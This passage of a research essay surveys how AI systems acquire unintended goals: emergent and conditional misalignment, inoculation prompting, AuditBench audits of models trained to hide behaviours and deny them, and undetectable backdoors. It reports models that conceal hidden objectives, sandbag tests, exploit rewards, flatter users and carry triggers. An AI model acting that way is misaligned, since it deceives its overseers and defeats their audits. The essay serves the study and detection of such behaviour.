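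When a stage has only a goal object in the maze, $J$ stops increasing once that object is worth $1/\tau$. Suppose $1/\tau$ is 2, every value starts at 0, and all features learn equally fast without affecting one another. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red already contributes 1, so training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5, cross at 0.5, and diamond stays at 1.

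An agent trained only on red crosses ends up valuing red at 1 and crosses at 1, so it has no preference between a blue cross and a red ring. The agent with the longer history values the ring at 1.5 and the cross at 0.5, so it picks the ring about 2.7 times as often. The example reproduces both the persistence of the early goal and the weak learning about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

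In the fitted model, features are learned at different speeds. If we ignore the small starting values, shape contributes about two thirds of a red cross's value and slightly less than half of a red diamond's, which is consistent with the preferences of the two corresponding agents.

Brown and Young measured prediction error on a scale where zero means the predicted frequencies are exactly right. For training histories left out of the fit, their method had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices left an error of 0.092. A version of the method that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.207, so earlier training helps to predict what an agent will do. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the method predicted the choices of agents with two stages with an error of 0.185,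 about half the error of treating every outcome as equally likely.

The order of the stages added surprisingly little accuracy. A version that ignored it had an error of 0.155. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, had suggested that training tends to select whichever goal takes the fewest parameters to specify, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more. Early goals did persist, which supports the commenter, but in these mazes the order of the goals mattered much less than which goals an agent had trained on.

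These results come from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they could have missed rare outcomes like the single exception among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents. They also knew which ten features to include. An observer who left out the feature an agent responds to, such as the brightness of one colour grid, could get a good fit and still be wrong about a new object. Brown and Young could fit the 57 numbers only because they could safely give hundreds of agents a choice between objects. An observer predicting an agent's behaviour in a situation that nobody can stage would have to assume that preferences form the same way there.

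### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Language models are trained in several stages, and a narrow late stage can change their behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, which Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on other narrow subjects has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

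When Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes. Two models can therefore learn to write the same insecure code but behave very differently elsewhere, depending on the reason the training prompts gave for wanting it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then answered unrelated questions the same way. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the trained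 model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish answers unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. To test this, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on this association suppressed the trait only after the model had learned the association.

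The technique also worked when Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code. When they told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, it still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misalignment almost vanished. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched instruction that didn't mention the error did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the technique reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings. Instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing it afterwards, so developers can compare candidate instructions in advance.

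### Using history to decide what to test

These methods make models look much better on standard tests, but they may only make the bad behaviour conditional. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. On the usual questions, such as how to make a quick buck, none of the model's answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. For a user bored on a fishing trip, the figure was 8.7%, compared with zero for a user bored on a road trip.

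"Behave well except near the sea" looks as contrived as Goodman's "grue" to someone who has only the test results, but it is a reasonable guess for someone who has seen the recipes. Knowing the training history here suggested which of countless possible questions were worth asking, though the model's behaviour still had to be tested.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when asked to format its answers like code, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also behaved well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembled code.

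Inoculation also leaves triggers, since the behaviour can return when the model is given the training instruction or one with a similar form but the opposite meaning. This matters in practice because Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). Dubiński and colleagues, however, found less conditional misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how such models are trained.

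Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that has its own entry in the model's vocabulary. They delete that entry before release, so no user can type the word. When they trained Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an existing form of inoculation and 0.1% after theirs. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of their three models lost some of the useful behaviour it should have learned.

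They conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it. A program that used each model's weights to search for prompts largely restored the behaviour in one model and partly restored it in another, but not in Qwen. A long record of ordinary conversations might look the same whether a behaviour was hidden or gone, but a developer who knew how the model had been trained would have reason to suspect it was hidden. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that marking data with a learned word can suppress misalignment while letting harmless styles such as German spread to other contexts, but that ordinary inoculation works better.

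### Traces that exist before the training

These broad effects may come partly from what a network contains before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on four unrelated kinds of bad data. All four acted on the same few directions in the network's internal activity. These directions existed before fine-tuning and seem to correspond to a kind of character. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

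Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on an individual test question before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers could find some of the situations where the goals differ before training the model that would fail in them.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. That is a fair warning about calling a direction a "persona", but the measured fall from 27.7% to zero doesn't depend on that name. The result comes from a single model.

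### Cheese signals in a maze network

An early attempt to find a goal inside a network studied the maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. About halfway through the agent's network, the activity forms 128 grids of 16×16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found in 2023 that eleven of these grids track the cheese, with high values at the spot that matches its position in the maze.

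To check whether the network used these signals, the researchers replaced them with signals from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers also often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there.

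This control was only partial. The agent sometimes ignored the altered signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. Changing all eleven grids worked slightly better than changing one, but moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. When they added a signal for the corner, the agent became more likely to go there, but subtracting the same signal did not make it less likely.

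Finding the cheese signals is good evidence against "reach the corner" as a complete description of the agent's goal, because a network that only sought the corner would not need them. But it doesn't establish when the agent will choose the cheese. A signal can also have little influence on behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic assigned a high value to the wall, but the agent ran straight through it. Mini and colleagues also had mazes with the cheese far from the corner, so they could observe the network in situations that separated the two goals.

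### Predicting the unfamiliar from the familiar

An observer who cannot see the agent in situations where the goals differ needs evidence from inside the agent, gathered in situations it has already met. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether this can work. They trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using only examples that fitted both of two rules. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. The string `(())` passes both rules and `(()` fails both, while `)(` passes only the first.

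All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like `)(`, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a cruder rule that they didn't use on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues then looked at the networks' *attention heads*, components that control which parts of the input a network draws on. On familiar strings, some networks had a head that reliably distinguished places where too many brackets had closed from places where they had not. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Knowing whether a network had such a head improved predictions of which rule it would follow, even for someone who already knew its depth and training settings. A second experiment, in which 79 networks turned English statements into questions, gave a similar result.

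This is a small version of what the corridor observer needs, with two rules that agree on all familiar inputs and an internal difference that predicts which one a network will follow elsewhere. But a mechanism found on familiar inputs may not work the same way on new ones. In the same experiment, on unfamiliar strings, a quarter of the most common type of these heads switched to favouring the opposite places. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

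Networks with one type of head tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more closely when the researchers disabled that head, so the head was hindering the rule. A feature can therefore predict behaviour without causing it. Across the five tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), however, causal features were better than other features at predicting whether a language model would answer correctly in new conditions.

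Li's method is hard to apply to a large AI system, mainly because it used hundreds of similar networks, whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings was already known, to work out what the heads meant. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a leading model with different, known goals. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, warns that explanations checked only on the data that produced them can give an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing whether they predict behaviour after a controlled change, which again requires some situations where the competing explanations differ.

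### Auditing models with planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well they find hidden goals by planting some in models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams asked to find the objective, without being told what it was, succeeded. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to models' outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

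Four teams and one model are too few for a reliable success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or deferring to users who are wrong. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

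The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

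Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation, but in 8 with a tool that breaks the network's activity into interpretable features, because features about AI policy helped it decide what to ask. Some of the tools that only sampled text did better, succeeding in 15 runs.

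Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Tools for examining the model's internals did not help reveal this behavior. The investigator found it by having the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users, and the investigator then tested how it treated them. This method recovered part of the training history from the model itself.

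These success rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should raise confidence in the intended goal. Suppose an audit would detect a hidden goal 58% of the time and has no false positives. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by $1/0.42$, or about 2.4, so odds of 9 to 1 become about 21 to 1. If the audit would detect a hidden goal only 22.2% of the time, the odds rise to about 11.6 to 1. Repeating the audit would add less evidence each time, because an audit is more likely to miss a goal that an earlier one missed.

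The calculation makes a favourable assumption about false positives. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. But a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools, since Haiku sometimes ignored the right evidence. In one case the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and Haiku asked generic questions even after a tool had pointed to competitive programming. It is also uncertain how well the rates apply to goals that nobody planted, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually over the whole of training.

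### Planted behaviour that nobody can feasibly find

Better tools can't remove this uncertainty completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a program that helps a bank decide on loans. The company plants a *backdoor* that lets anyone with the secret key change the program's decision by altering an application very slightly.

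They prove two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first covers any classifier, provided the customer can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. The company can plant a backdoor such that no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the altered program differs from the original. The second covers only certain simple kinds of network, but no efficient method can distinguish a network with a backdoor from one without, even if the customer can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work extended this kind of result to a class of neural networks and language models, using stronger assumptions.

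These theorems are about behaviours that someone plants on purpose. They give no reason to think that a goal learned in ordinary training would be so well hidden, and an audit can still find many behaviours that nobody hid so carefully. But they do rule out an efficient inspection that could clear every network, whoever made it.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers could instead check how the network was trained. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would protect against a dishonest trainer, though it would require considerably more computation. It wouldn't help if training done as agreed still produced the wrong goal, as it did when Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents.
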